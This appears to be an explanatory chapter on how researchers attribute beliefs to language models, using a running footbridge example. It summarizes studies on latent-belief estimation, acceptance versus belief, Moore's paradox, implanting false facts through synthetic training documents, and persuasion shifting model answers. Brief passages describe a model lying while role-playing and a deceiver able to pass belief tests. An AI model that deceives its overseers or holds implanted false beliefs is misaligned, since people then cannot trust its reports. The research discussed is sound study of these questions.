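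One remedy is to measure the leaning and correct for it. The researcher replaces the claim with a meaningless placeholder and looks at the probabilities again. If "yes" now gets 0.4 and "no" 0.6, the model leans towards "no" even with no claim to judge. Dividing the original odds of 3 to 1 by these odds of 2 to 3 gives 4.5 to 1, or a credence of about 0.82 instead of 0.75. However, it is hard to be sure that any placeholder is meaningless when the context contains a hundred pages about a footbridge, since the model may take it to refer to something in the dossier.

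### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as an unreliable reading of a hidden quantity rather than as the belief itself, much as a nurse might estimate a temperature from several inaccurate thermometers. This quantity, the *latent belief* *z*, is a number between 0 and 1. If the model behaves as though it has a belief about the matter, then *z*, estimated from some of its answers, should predict the others.

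They tested this in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile, taken from a US health survey, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game some players secretly play werewolves and the others try to find them. The model reads the transcript of a game up to some point, as one of the players would see it, and the question is whether another player is a werewolf.
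- **Social science.** The model reads the materials of a survey experiment, and the question is whether the average response was higher in one condition than in the other.

For each case they asked for sixteen outputs. Three report a probability, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one as a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen are decisions. One has no rule attached, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve put four decision problems in three ways each. For screening, these might be a rule to screen if the probability of disease is at least one third, a statement that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. Anyone who simply maximizes the expected result would answer all three the same way, because each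 favors "yes" exactly when the probability is above one third.

For a decision, the link between *z* and the answer is

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*).

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model says "yes" to question *j* (screen the patient, accept the bet). Logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which is 0 when *x* is one half, positive above that and negative below. αⱼ reflects how ready the model is to say "yes" to that question in general, and βⱼ reflects how closely its answer follows the belief. The model's threshold, where it is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", is logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. With α = 1.4 and β = 2, for example, the threshold is a belief of about one third. The model then says "yes" about 80% of the time at *z* = 0.5 and about 20% of the time at *z* = 0.2.

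The thresholds help distinguish between the two advisers in the previous section, one confident that the deck would fail and the other extremely averse to accidents. Given the costs in that example, the first would close a bridge whenever the probability of failure exceeded 0.5, and the second whenever it exceeded 0.05. A decision about one bridge isn't enough to tell them apart, but decisions about several hundred are, because each adviser's threshold stays the same while *z* varies from bridge to bridge. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probabilities a model states will, on average, equal *z*, which fixes the scale.

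They estimated the αs, βs and other fixed quantities from some of the cases, separately for each language model and domain. In new cases, they estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The method doesn't use the true state, so a model could be wrong about every patient and still have a well-defined *z*. This matters for the footbridge, where the belief in question is false.

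### Why the link has to be simple

If any link between *z* and the answers were allowed, success would mean very little, because a single number can encode every answer. One could write a model's thirteen decisions as a row of ones and zeros, put "0." in front and call the result *z*. This *z* would reproduce every decision, even if the model had made each one at random.

Predicting new answers is a harder test, but even passing it doesn't guarantee that the model has a belief. Suppose a model accepted a bet on closure whenever *z* was between 0.4 and 0.6, and declined it otherwise. We could predict the model's choice from *z*, but *z* could hardly be its confidence that the bridge should close, because more confidence ought to make the bet more attractive. Wilder argues in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that to have them it must be predictable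 in the way a roughly rational agent would be.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) work out what that way is in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They consider an agent who tends to choose the action with the higher expected value, but may choose somewhat randomly or favour a default. Their only assumption about what the agent values is that the value of an action depends only on the action and the true state of the world (whether the patient is sick or healthy, say), and not on the case description. Without this assumption, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the model likes screening one patient and dislikes screening another, without attributing any belief about kidneys to it.

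Two conditions follow. First, the belief must be *sufficient*, meaning that once we know it, we should learn nothing more from the agent's choice about whether the patient is ill. If we do, the agent has information that the supposed belief leaves out. Second, choices must be *monotone*, meaning that as the belief in illness rises, the agent should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Sufficiency alone is not enough. An agent that reported random probabilities and acted at random would pass the sufficiency test, since its choices would contain no information about whether the patient is ill, but it would fail the monotonicity test because its choices would not respond to the reported probabilities.

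Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent meets both conditions, its reports and choices on those cases could also have come from a nearly rational agent that really holds the belief. They compare passing the tests to failing to refute the belief report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

The formula for *z* assumes much of this. Smolin and Wilder require every β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. They also treat the sixteen answers as independent once *z* is known, so *z* has to account for everything the answers have in common. These restrictions could have made the predictions poor if models' answers had a more complicated structure. To check, they tried using two hidden numbers instead of one and, separately, allowing a more flexible relationship between *z* and the answers. Neither change detectably improved the predictions,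 which suggests that the simple formula reflects a pattern in the data rather than just imposing one.

### How well one number predicts

The study covers nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. One measure of success is the *concordance index*. Among pairs of cases in which the model gave different answers to the same question, it is the share that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Another measure is *R*², which shows how much smaller the errors are than those from always predicting the average answer.

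For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder report concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R*² between 60% and 90%, whether they predicted the decisions from the probability reports or the reports from the decisions. Weaker models did much worse, and the scores broadly followed an independent ranking of the models' general ability. The strongest models came close to acting on a fixed threshold, almost always saying "no" below it and "yes" above it. For the weak models, a higher *z* made "yes" only somewhat more likely.

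In these tests the observer had already seen the model answer the same kind of question about other cases. Smolin and Wilder then removed that help. They replaced the separate α and β for each question with a single pair and put in the threshold τⱼ that the instructions imply:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τⱼ)].

This formula applies to questions the observer has never seen the model answer, as long as they imply a threshold. In one test, α and β were estimated from two of the three ways of putting a decision and used to predict answers to the third. Another test estimated them in two domains and predicted answers in a third. The last test changed both at once, for example predicting bets about werewolves from data with no bets and no games of Werewolf. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly, and *R*² was roughly 60% to 80%.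 For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than on familiar questions.

The transfer results are the best evidence here for attributing beliefs. A statistical formula fitted to one kind of question might pick up habits specific to that question, but those habits seem less likely to carry over from kidney screening to bets on a party game. We would expect the results to transfer if the model were combining a degree of belief with a stated rule.

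Interpretationists, whose test of belief is prediction, can take these results as support for attributing beliefs to models. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs. The coherence may also come from the written reasoning that every prompt asked for before the answer. A strong model may estimate a probability in that reasoning and then apply the rule it has been given, in which case the answers agree because the model reaches similar estimates each time. This is compatible with interpretationism, but it would be a mistake to think of *z* as a number already present in the network before the question is asked. The branching experiment, which compares separate runs of reasoning about one case, also suggests that the reasoning helps to form the belief.

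### Whether asking for a number is enough

Asking the model how confident it is would be quicker than asking sixteen questions about every claim, but the figure it reports can be misleading. Keeling and Street point out that a single reported figure is partly due to chance, because the software samples it from several that the model might have given. Even when the model gives about the same figure each time, that figure can have little to do with what the model does.

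Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the stated number alone with predictions from all the other answers. For the best models, the number alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance. For instance, if all the answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the number alone would give at least 0.86. For weak models, the share was much smaller.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. They used four medical tasks and asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that one couldn't influence the other. In all sixteen combinations of task and model, the decision contained some information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability did not, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced errors in predicting the condition by about 5%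 on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and by about 15% for Llama-4 Scout. These models are earlier than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, and the two papers measure different things, but both indicate that a strong model's stated probability is a good but imperfect summary of its belief.

A model's stated probability can also be informative when its choices don't seem to match it. Suppose a model puts the probability of closure at 60% and then declines a bet that wins two points if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. To maximize expected points, it should accept the bet at any probability above one third. Smolin and Wilder found mismatches like this in weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent rule. Such a model may just be averse to gambling, as many people are. If its threshold for bets is always higher,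 an observer who learns that threshold can still use its belief to predict what it will do. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

### Three answers about the footbridge and a bet

The method can be tried by hand on C. A bet needs an event that somebody can check, so let C count as true if an independent inspector finds that the safety rules call for closure before winter. Suppose that earlier cases have given α = 0 and β = 2. The odds of a "yes" are then the square of the odds of *z* divided by the odds of the threshold. In three fresh conversations, each containing the dossier, the model answers as follows:

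- Asked for the probability of C, it says 0.7.
- Told to recommend closure if the probability of C is at least 50%, it recommends closure.
- Told that a needless closure is four times as costly as a missed one, which implies a threshold of 80%, it recommends leaving the bridge open.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that *z* can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that all three are equally likely beforehand. The table shows how well each value explains each answer. For example, if *z* is 0.8, its odds are 4 and the odds of the 50% threshold are 1, so the odds of recommending closure are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The column for the stated number uses a beta distribution (a bell-like curve), as Smolin and Wilder do, here with precision 10. The entries in that column are relative likelihoods, which can exceed 1.

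| *z* | Says 0.7 | Closes at 50% | Leaves open at 80% | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.0006 | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1.78 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 59% |

The average of the three values, weighted by the last column, is about 0.68. The model probably leans towards closure without being sure of it.

The fourth question is a bet that wins two points if C is true and loses one if it is false, so the threshold is one third. A model at 0.8 would accept it 98% of the time, a model at 0.5 80% of the time, and a model at 0.2 20% of the time. Weighting these by the shares gives about a 91% chance that the model will accept. For a bet that wins one point and loses four, the same calculation gives about 32%. If the model turned down the first bet and took the second, a single belief would explain its answers badly,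 and repeated failures like this would count against attributing any belief about C to it at all.

### Which parts of the dossier does the model believe?

In all of these experiments, the model gets a complete description and one question about it. The officer's question, by contrast, comes after eighty turns, with the model's own earlier answers in the context, and nobody has asked the model for a probability or offered it a bet. Smolin and Wilder leave to later work the question of whether belief-based predictions succeed beyond single decisions. In his blog post, Wilder also calls the tasks in the earlier paper simple and thinks more complicated settings would be a harder test.

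Each *z* also concerns a single yes-or-no content, so running the procedure separately for T, R and C would not show how the beliefs fit together. If *z* is 0.7 for T and 0.7 for R, a coherent credence in "T and R" could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and the warning about rot depends on both. The researcher might also ask for conditional probabilities. For a coherent model, multiplying its credence in each possible deck material by its credence in C given that material, then adding the products, should give its credence in C. Yamin and colleagues checked sums of this type in their medical tasks and found that the totals often didn't match, even where the models' decisions matched their stated probabilities fairly well.

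A more serious difficulty with the footbridge is that every question comes with the dossier, so *z* is the model's belief given everything in the dossier, including the false entry. A value of 0.68 for C may depend on the timber entry, on an inspection note about loose railings, or on both, and the sixteen answers would look much the same in each case. Asking about T directly helps only partly, because *z* would also be high for the model from the previous section that only aims to agree with the officer's papers. To distinguish that model from one that believes T, the researcher would have to alter the dossier and see which answers change.

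## Believing, assuming for the sake of argument, and playing a part

Suppose the researcher edits the schedule so that it lists a steel deck, and the warning about rot disappears. She has learned that the model's advice depended on the timber entry, but not that the model believed the entry. People often rely on claims they don't believe. An engineer may price a job from a client's drawings even though she suspects they are out of date, and an actor may warn the audience of a storm on a clear night.

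### Ways of treating a claim as true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief, roughly, as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. Besides dispositions like those on Schwitzgebel's list, the entry mentions surprise and reliance. Someone who believes that the deck is timber will tend to be surprised if it turns out to be steel, and to rely on its being timber when making plans.

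*Acceptance* is treating a claim as true for the purposes of a conversation or task, whether or not one believes it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) define it similarly, and the idea comes mainly from Stalnaker. Stalnaker (2002) describes a conversation in which Alice takes something false for granted and Bob doesn't correct her because doing so would be a distraction. Bob accepts the claim without believing it. Stalnaker uses the word broadly, so believing a claim is one way of accepting it.

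Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim as a guide to action in one setting but not in another. For instance, an official might assume that work will cost the highest of three quotes when she sets a budget, but not when a friend asks what she thinks it will cost. Her evidence, and presumably her belief, is the same both times.

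The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen emphasized control more. He held that we can decide what to accept, whereas belief is a disposition we can't simply choose to have. He also held that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing. If he is right, a model that merely accepts T has no degree of acceptance for the researcher to measure. The model might treat T as certain within the task and still give T a probability of 0.6 when she asks for one.

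*Supposition* is more limited than acceptance in Bratman's sense. We suppose something to see what follows, and the conclusion stays conditional. If the officer writes, "Suppose the deck is timber. When should we close?", the answer "before winter" commits the model only to the claim that the bridge should close before winter if the deck is timber. When the model accepts T in giving advice, the advice is unconditional, and the officer may act on it and close the bridge. In *pretence*, the claim is true in a story or game, and nobody is supposed to act on it outside the story or game.

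*Going along* with a user is a separate attitude that depends on what the user thinks. A model that treats T as true only because the officer does would drop T as soon as she changed her mind, even if she gave no reason. These attitudes can occur together. The model could believe T and also accept it for the task, just as an actor playing a doctor may believe every medical claim in the script.

### Is the deck really timber?

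The model may have read the schedule and believed it, or it may have accepted it because its job was to work from the dossier. It may be continuing a scenario by writing what a helpful adviser would write in a conversation that starts with such papers. Or it may be going along with the officer.

The phrase "the timber deck" is little help in deciding between these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in Stalnaker's theory, an assertion the other speakers accept joins the *common ground*, the claims that everyone in the conversation takes for granted, and later remarks can presuppose it. If pasting in the schedule counts as asserting what is in it, T may have been common ground since the first turn. Anyone who had accepted T would then speak of "the timber deck", whether or not they believed T.

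The model's silence is slightly better evidence. An adviser who doubted T might not mention her doubt during a discussion of the sign, for the same reason that Bob didn't correct Alice. But she would have a strong reason to mention it at turn 80, when the advice depends on T.

The officer could also ask further questions. Each hypothesis makes different predictions about the replies.

| The model | "Is the deck really timber?" | The stakes rise | "How do you know?" |
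|---|---|---|---|
| believes T | Says yes, as confidently as the schedule warrants | Is as confident of T as before, but may advise a check | Cites the schedule as evidence |
| accepts T for the task | Says that the schedule lists it as timber | May stop relying on T until somebody confirms it | Cites the schedule as what it was given to work from |
| is continuing a scenario | Says yes, as the adviser in the scenario would | Does whatever suits the scenario | Gives a source that suits the scenario, perhaps an invented one |
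| goes along with the officer | Backs down if she sounds doubtful | Follows her lead | Points to her papers |

Real replies will be harder to classify. The word "really" suggests that the officer has doubts, and her doubts are some evidence against T, so a model that believes T might hedge too. A better test would be to ask "It's timber, isn't it?" in one copy of the conversation and "It's steel, isn't it?" in another. A model that is going along with her should say yes to both. A model that believes T should correct her in the second copy, but so should a model that has only accepted the schedule.

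Asking directly about belief can also produce misleading answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that models given prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" answer "no" more often when X is false, even though the user has just said that she believes it. They may be answering whether X is true instead. Models could make the same mistake when asked whether the officer believes the schedule, or whether they believe it themselves.

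Raising the stakes is a useful test only if we separate the model's confidence from its advice. Say the officer is about to order £20,000 of replacement boards, which will be useless if the deck is steel, and a £200 site visit would settle the matter. If *q* is the model's probability for T, the visit is worth paying for when

(1 − *q*) × 20,000 > 200,

which is whenever *q* is below 0.99. A model that is 95% sure of T should recommend the visit, since the expected waste is £1,000. If the order were for £1,000 of boards, the expected waste would be only £50, and the same model should advise going ahead. So advice to check does not show that the model lacked the belief. The researcher should look at *q* itself, which ought to be the same in both cases, because the price of boards is no evidence about what the deck is made of.

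Asking for the source is the weakest of the three tests. A sensible believer and a model that has merely accepted T would both cite the schedule, since neither has any other evidence. An invented source, such as a site inspection, would fit the scenario hypothesis better. But models also make up sources for things they otherwise treat as true, and a model's explanation may not describe what led to its answer.

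In principle, a change of purpose should distinguish belief from acceptance, because someone who accepted T for one task isn't committed to it in the next. The officer could ask about fire risk, or whether a welder can work on the deck. But she wants the truth about the bridge in each case, and a model that accepts the dossier as its basis for helping her will rely on T every time. If it relies on T for every purpose she could have, including ordering materials and warning the public, an interpretationist will say that it believes T. A representationalist would still want evidence from inside the network.

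### From assertion to belief

We usually infer what people believe from what they assert. If a colleague tells us that the deck is timber, we conclude that she believes it, unless we suspect her of lying. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed how closely assertion and belief are connected. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but it would be absurd to assert.

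In the footbridge example, the officer's colleague can truthfully say, "The deck is steel, but the model doesn't believe that it is." If the model wrote, "The deck is steel, but I don't believe that it is", the sentence would sound absurd, even though it would attribute the same lack of belief to the same system. According to Moore, this is because anyone who asserts something implies that they believe or know it. The first half of the model's sentence would therefore imply a belief that the second half denies.

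This does not let us infer the model's beliefs from its answer. A speaker can imply that they believe something without believing it, as liars do. A speaker can also produce words without asserting them, for example by reading them aloud. If the officer asks for a summary of the dossier and the model writes, "The deck is untreated timber", it may only be reporting the dossier's contents. And in "The timber deck will rot", the model presupposes T without asserting it, as Alice did with her false claim and as Bob could have done in his reply.

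Philosophers also disagree about when it is proper to assert something. Under the *belief norm*, you should assert only what you believe. Under the *justification norm*, you should assert only what you have proper justification for. Suppose a visitor on a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results but can't shake the feeling that the glass will give way. She can properly say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is," under the justification norm but not under the belief norm. If the justification norm is correct, even a speaker who always asserts properly may sometimes assert what she doesn't believe.

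Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models understand the connection between asserting and believing. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models from the openly available Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and had a speaker called Robin say each one with three different endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay", and the flatly contradictory "but it isn't". The models judged whether what Robin said made sense.

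Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often. People rank the sentences in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentence did not make any family of models accept it more often, so the models were not just recognising a familiar string of words.

In the next version, a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she isn't vouching for the worksheet. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned in writing first, and by 40 when they didn't. The classroom setting alone had a much smaller effect. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half is Robin's own remark, acceptance changed by −4 points with written reasoning and 10 without. For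 the harmless sentence, the changes were 6 and 15 points.

The next experiment asked whether these judgements come from thinking about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. To get a model's "speaker", they asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. To get its "listener", they gave it the sentence and asked how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow the rule

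P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, the last factor is zero. The listener should then rule that situation out, however common it is.

The models often failed to do this. When they reasoned first, a model's listener still considered possible between 27% and 58% of the situations in which its speaker would not say Moore's sentence, depending on the family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%. Each model ran with and without reasoning, which gave 24 cases, and the listener matched the speaker in every situation in only 4 of them.

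Most of the mismatches involved someone like the visitor on the skywalk. As speakers, most of the models followed the belief norm and had Robin say the skywalk was not safe, but as listeners they thought she might well have said, "It's safe, but I don't believe it is", which only the justification norm allows. A possible explanation comes from the models' written reasoning, in which 70% of the samples without a background story rejected Moore's sentence by citing a rule about assertion or the paradox itself. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, although they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its judgement.

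The experiment is little direct evidence of whether the models themselves are sincere. Even the "speaker" is a prediction about Robin, and nobody compared what a model asserted with what it believed. The results do undermine one argument for trusting a model's assertions, that a model understands that speakers should believe what they assert, and so must believe what it asserts itself. Understanding this wouldn't guarantee sincerity anyway, since a perjurer understands it too. But a model with inconsistent expectations of Robin could still be sincere, as could a person who has never thought about the norms of assertion.

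### When a description works as an instruction

Whether a model's sentence is an assertion can depend on how the model interprets its situation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that text meant as background information may work as an instruction to play a part. One of their prompts describes a secret agent who guards classified documents and is concealing an incident from the President. When the President asks whether everything is secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro says yes, and adds stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. This reply is a lie if the model believes that it is the agent, but not if it takes the prompt as a request for fiction and is speaking as an actor would.

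A similar prompt may instead change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They think Gemini may really have changed its view of itself, and suggest that whether a prompt has this effect depends partly on how plausible it is.

The officer's dossier is more plausible than the secret agent's story, and she hasn't asked the model to play a part. But a researcher's hundred pages about an invented bridge may look like an exercise. A model that treats them as one could answer every question about the deck correctly within the exercise without believing anything about a real deck. Asking the model whether it thinks the bridge is real may not help, because it may not have considered the question before being asked.

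### How deeply a supplied fact goes

The claims in a prompt can also be compared with claims a model learned in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models 24 false facts and tested how closely each one behaved like ordinary knowledge. Some were plausible events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and some were conceivable events from before then. The rest were subtle technical errors or obvious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

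They supplied each fact in three ways. For the prompt, they had Claude write 20 versions meant to be as convincing as possible and kept the one that worked best. For training, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The third method, editing the weights directly, worked badly throughout.

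Their first criterion for depth of belief is generality, whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believed this should use the higher temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Both the prompted and the trained models generally applied false facts in this way, although they did worse with the obvious falsehoods. The officer's model does well on T by this criterion, since it used the timber entry to answer a question about timing.

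The second criterion is robustness under pressure. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The trained models mostly kept to the false fact unless it was obviously false, while the prompted models often gave it up. In a separate test with a trained Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect, and the model switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

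Slocum and colleagues also told models to pretend that a fact was true. These models did well when asked about the fact directly, but badly when told to scrutinise their answers. So a direct question such as "Is the deck timber?" may not distinguish pretence from belief.

Pretence also made a difference in training. Labelling the documents as false barely weakened the resulting beliefs, except when the claims were obviously false. But when the researchers trained a model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend, the model stopped treating the fact as true once they removed the instruction.

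The third criterion is whether the network represents the false fact as it represents true ones. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the false facts as true, whether they came from the prompt or from training. A harder test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and probes trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but they missed the trained-in events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the artificial documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

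The paper concludes that prompting does not produce genuine belief. This is reasonable for a prompt that contradicts what the model already knows, because the model has an earlier belief to return to when somebody challenges it. It is less convincing for T. Unless the dossier was in its training data, the model has no earlier belief about this deck, and it can't work out what the deck is made of from common sense or first principles.

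The robustness tests are also hard to apply to a claim with a single source. If an engineer whose only source is the dossier hears that something she was told is false, she should become less sure of T, and she may well have believed T until then. Staying just as sure would be no better a sign of belief if, as Helton thinks, believers must be able to revise their beliefs.

A fairer test for the footbridge would compare T with other entries in the dossier, such as the length of the span, that are as well supported as T and as new to the model. The researcher could ask the model to look for mistakes in the dossier without hinting at where they are. If it rejects T but not the span length, it was probably less committed to T than its advice suggested. If it rejects both, it may simply have stopped trusting the dossier. The researcher would also have to choose when to ask. The debates in the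 experiment lasted four turns, but the officer's conversation lasted eighty, and the model's commitment to T could have changed in that time.

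## How long conversations change a model's answers

The officer's model reads the schedule at turn 1 and warns about rot at turn 80. Suppose the researcher copies the conversation at both points and asks each copy how likely the deck is to be timber. The first copy answers 87% and the second 97%. If the officer uploaded a drawing of wooden boards in between, the rise could be rational. If they discussed only drainage, something other than evidence changed the answer. The model might also have started playing the role of a confident bridge inspector, in which case 97% is the answer it gives as the inspector, and its own belief may not have changed.

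### Before and after talking or reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the question again. They measured *stated beliefs* by asking models to support or oppose a claim, or to rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. They measured *behaviour* by giving models tasks in which their choice of action, often between software tools, implied a view. Picking a vegan restaurant, for example, might imply support for veganism. Another language model judged which view each action implied.

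Between the two rounds of questions, the models did one of four things. In a debate, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. The questions for these two activities came from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would accept and another refuse on safety grounds. In the other two activities, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched the same topics on the web, with nobody trying to persuade it. It then answered 51 survey questions on matters such as gun control, as it had before the activity.

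The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, with stated beliefs first and behaviour second. The persuasion column is for supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
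| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

These are all 2025 models, and newer ones have replaced most of them, so the percentages may not hold for the assistants people use now. The later experiments in this section mostly use small open models and cover narrower questions, so they don't show whether the percentages hold for current assistants.

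Geng and colleagues varied persuasion from two to ten rounds and found that most of the change in stated beliefs came early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. They also compared the effects of reading 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. More reading generally changed more answers when the texts were conservative, but with progressive texts an answer usually changed early or not at all. The models' initial answers leaned progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. Research probably had less effect on stated beliefs because the software collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

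The first row shows that GPT-5 changed most of its answers within ten rounds, but a changed answer is not always a changed moral belief. Half of the questions in the debates were requests that a model could refuse, and a changed answer to one of those is a changed decision about whether to help. The dilemmas and survey questions are more about values than facts, unlike the question of what a deck is made of. A model that answers partly at random will also change some answers when asked twice. And the totals for stated beliefs and behaviour don't show whether the same views changed in both. To attribute a new belief about veganism, an interpretationist would need the model to state the new view and also book a different restaurant.

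Some of the changes could be rational, since a good argument about a dilemma should sometimes change a model's answer. But all five persuasion techniques worked about equally well on GPT-5, changing between 60.8% and 72.7% of its stated beliefs. Telling it that high-status people held the opposing view changed 64.4%, even though such endorsements are weak evidence about a moral dilemma. This suggests that much of the change didn't depend on the quality of the reasons. An experiment could test this by giving a model strong and weak arguments of the same length, since a model that responds to reasons should shift more after the strong ones.

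The researcher could also test whether the model was convinced or had only conceded the point for the rest of the conversation, which would be a changed assumption. One way is to put the opponent's arguments in a document and ask the question again in a new conversation that includes it. The arguments would still be in the context, but there would be no opponent to agree with and no record of the model's concessions. If the model went back to its first answer, it had probably only been conceding.

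Geng and colleagues tried something similar for reading. They found the sentences in each text that were closest in topic to the survey question, then either blanked them out or showed the model only those sentences. Blanking them out had no consistent effect, and they conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information. Grok 4's results on conservative texts only partly support this. With up to 200 relevant sentences blanked out, the model still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers, about as many as with the full text. But it also changed 90% after reading just 50 of those sentences, so they were enough to change its answers even though they weren't necessary. A long book repeats its outlook, so either the argument or the tone could have survived the cuts. The model may also have taken the book as a hint about whose opinions to give. Asking "What would the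 author of this book say?" in one copy of the conversation and "What would you advise a reader who disagrees with it?" in another would test for that.

### How evidence should add up

To say that an answer changed too much, we need to know how much it should have changed. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account, the new odds of a claim equal the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

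Suppose that before reading the dossier, the model treats a steel deck as three times as likely as a timber one for a footbridge like this, so the odds of timber are 1 to 3. If a schedule is 20 times as likely to list timber when the deck is timber as when it isn't, a schedule listing timber raises the odds to 20 to 3, a probability of 0.87. If an independent drawing also shows timber, and such a drawing is five times as likely for a timber deck, the odds rise to 100 to 3, a probability of 0.97. A model that updates perfectly could therefore reach the researcher's second figure even though the deck is not timber.

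Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log odds = old log odds + log of the evidence's strength.

Each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever order the pieces come in. If three letters in the dossier copied the word "timber" from the schedule, they would add almost nothing, because a mistake in the schedule would appear in all of them.

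Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether examples in a model's context add up in roughly this way. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as someone with a certain personality would, for instance a psychopath who will do whatever it takes to get what he wants. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same way. Their formula for the log odds that the model gives to this personality, after *N* examples, is

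log odds = *b* + γ × *N*^(1 − α).

Here *b* is the log odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α reflects how quickly further examples come to add less. If α were 0, every example would count equally. If *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the last term is the square root of *N*, and the probability is 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16, 88% after 36 and 98% after 64. So a model's answers can seem almost unchanged for a while and then change quite suddenly, although the evidence has been adding up throughout.

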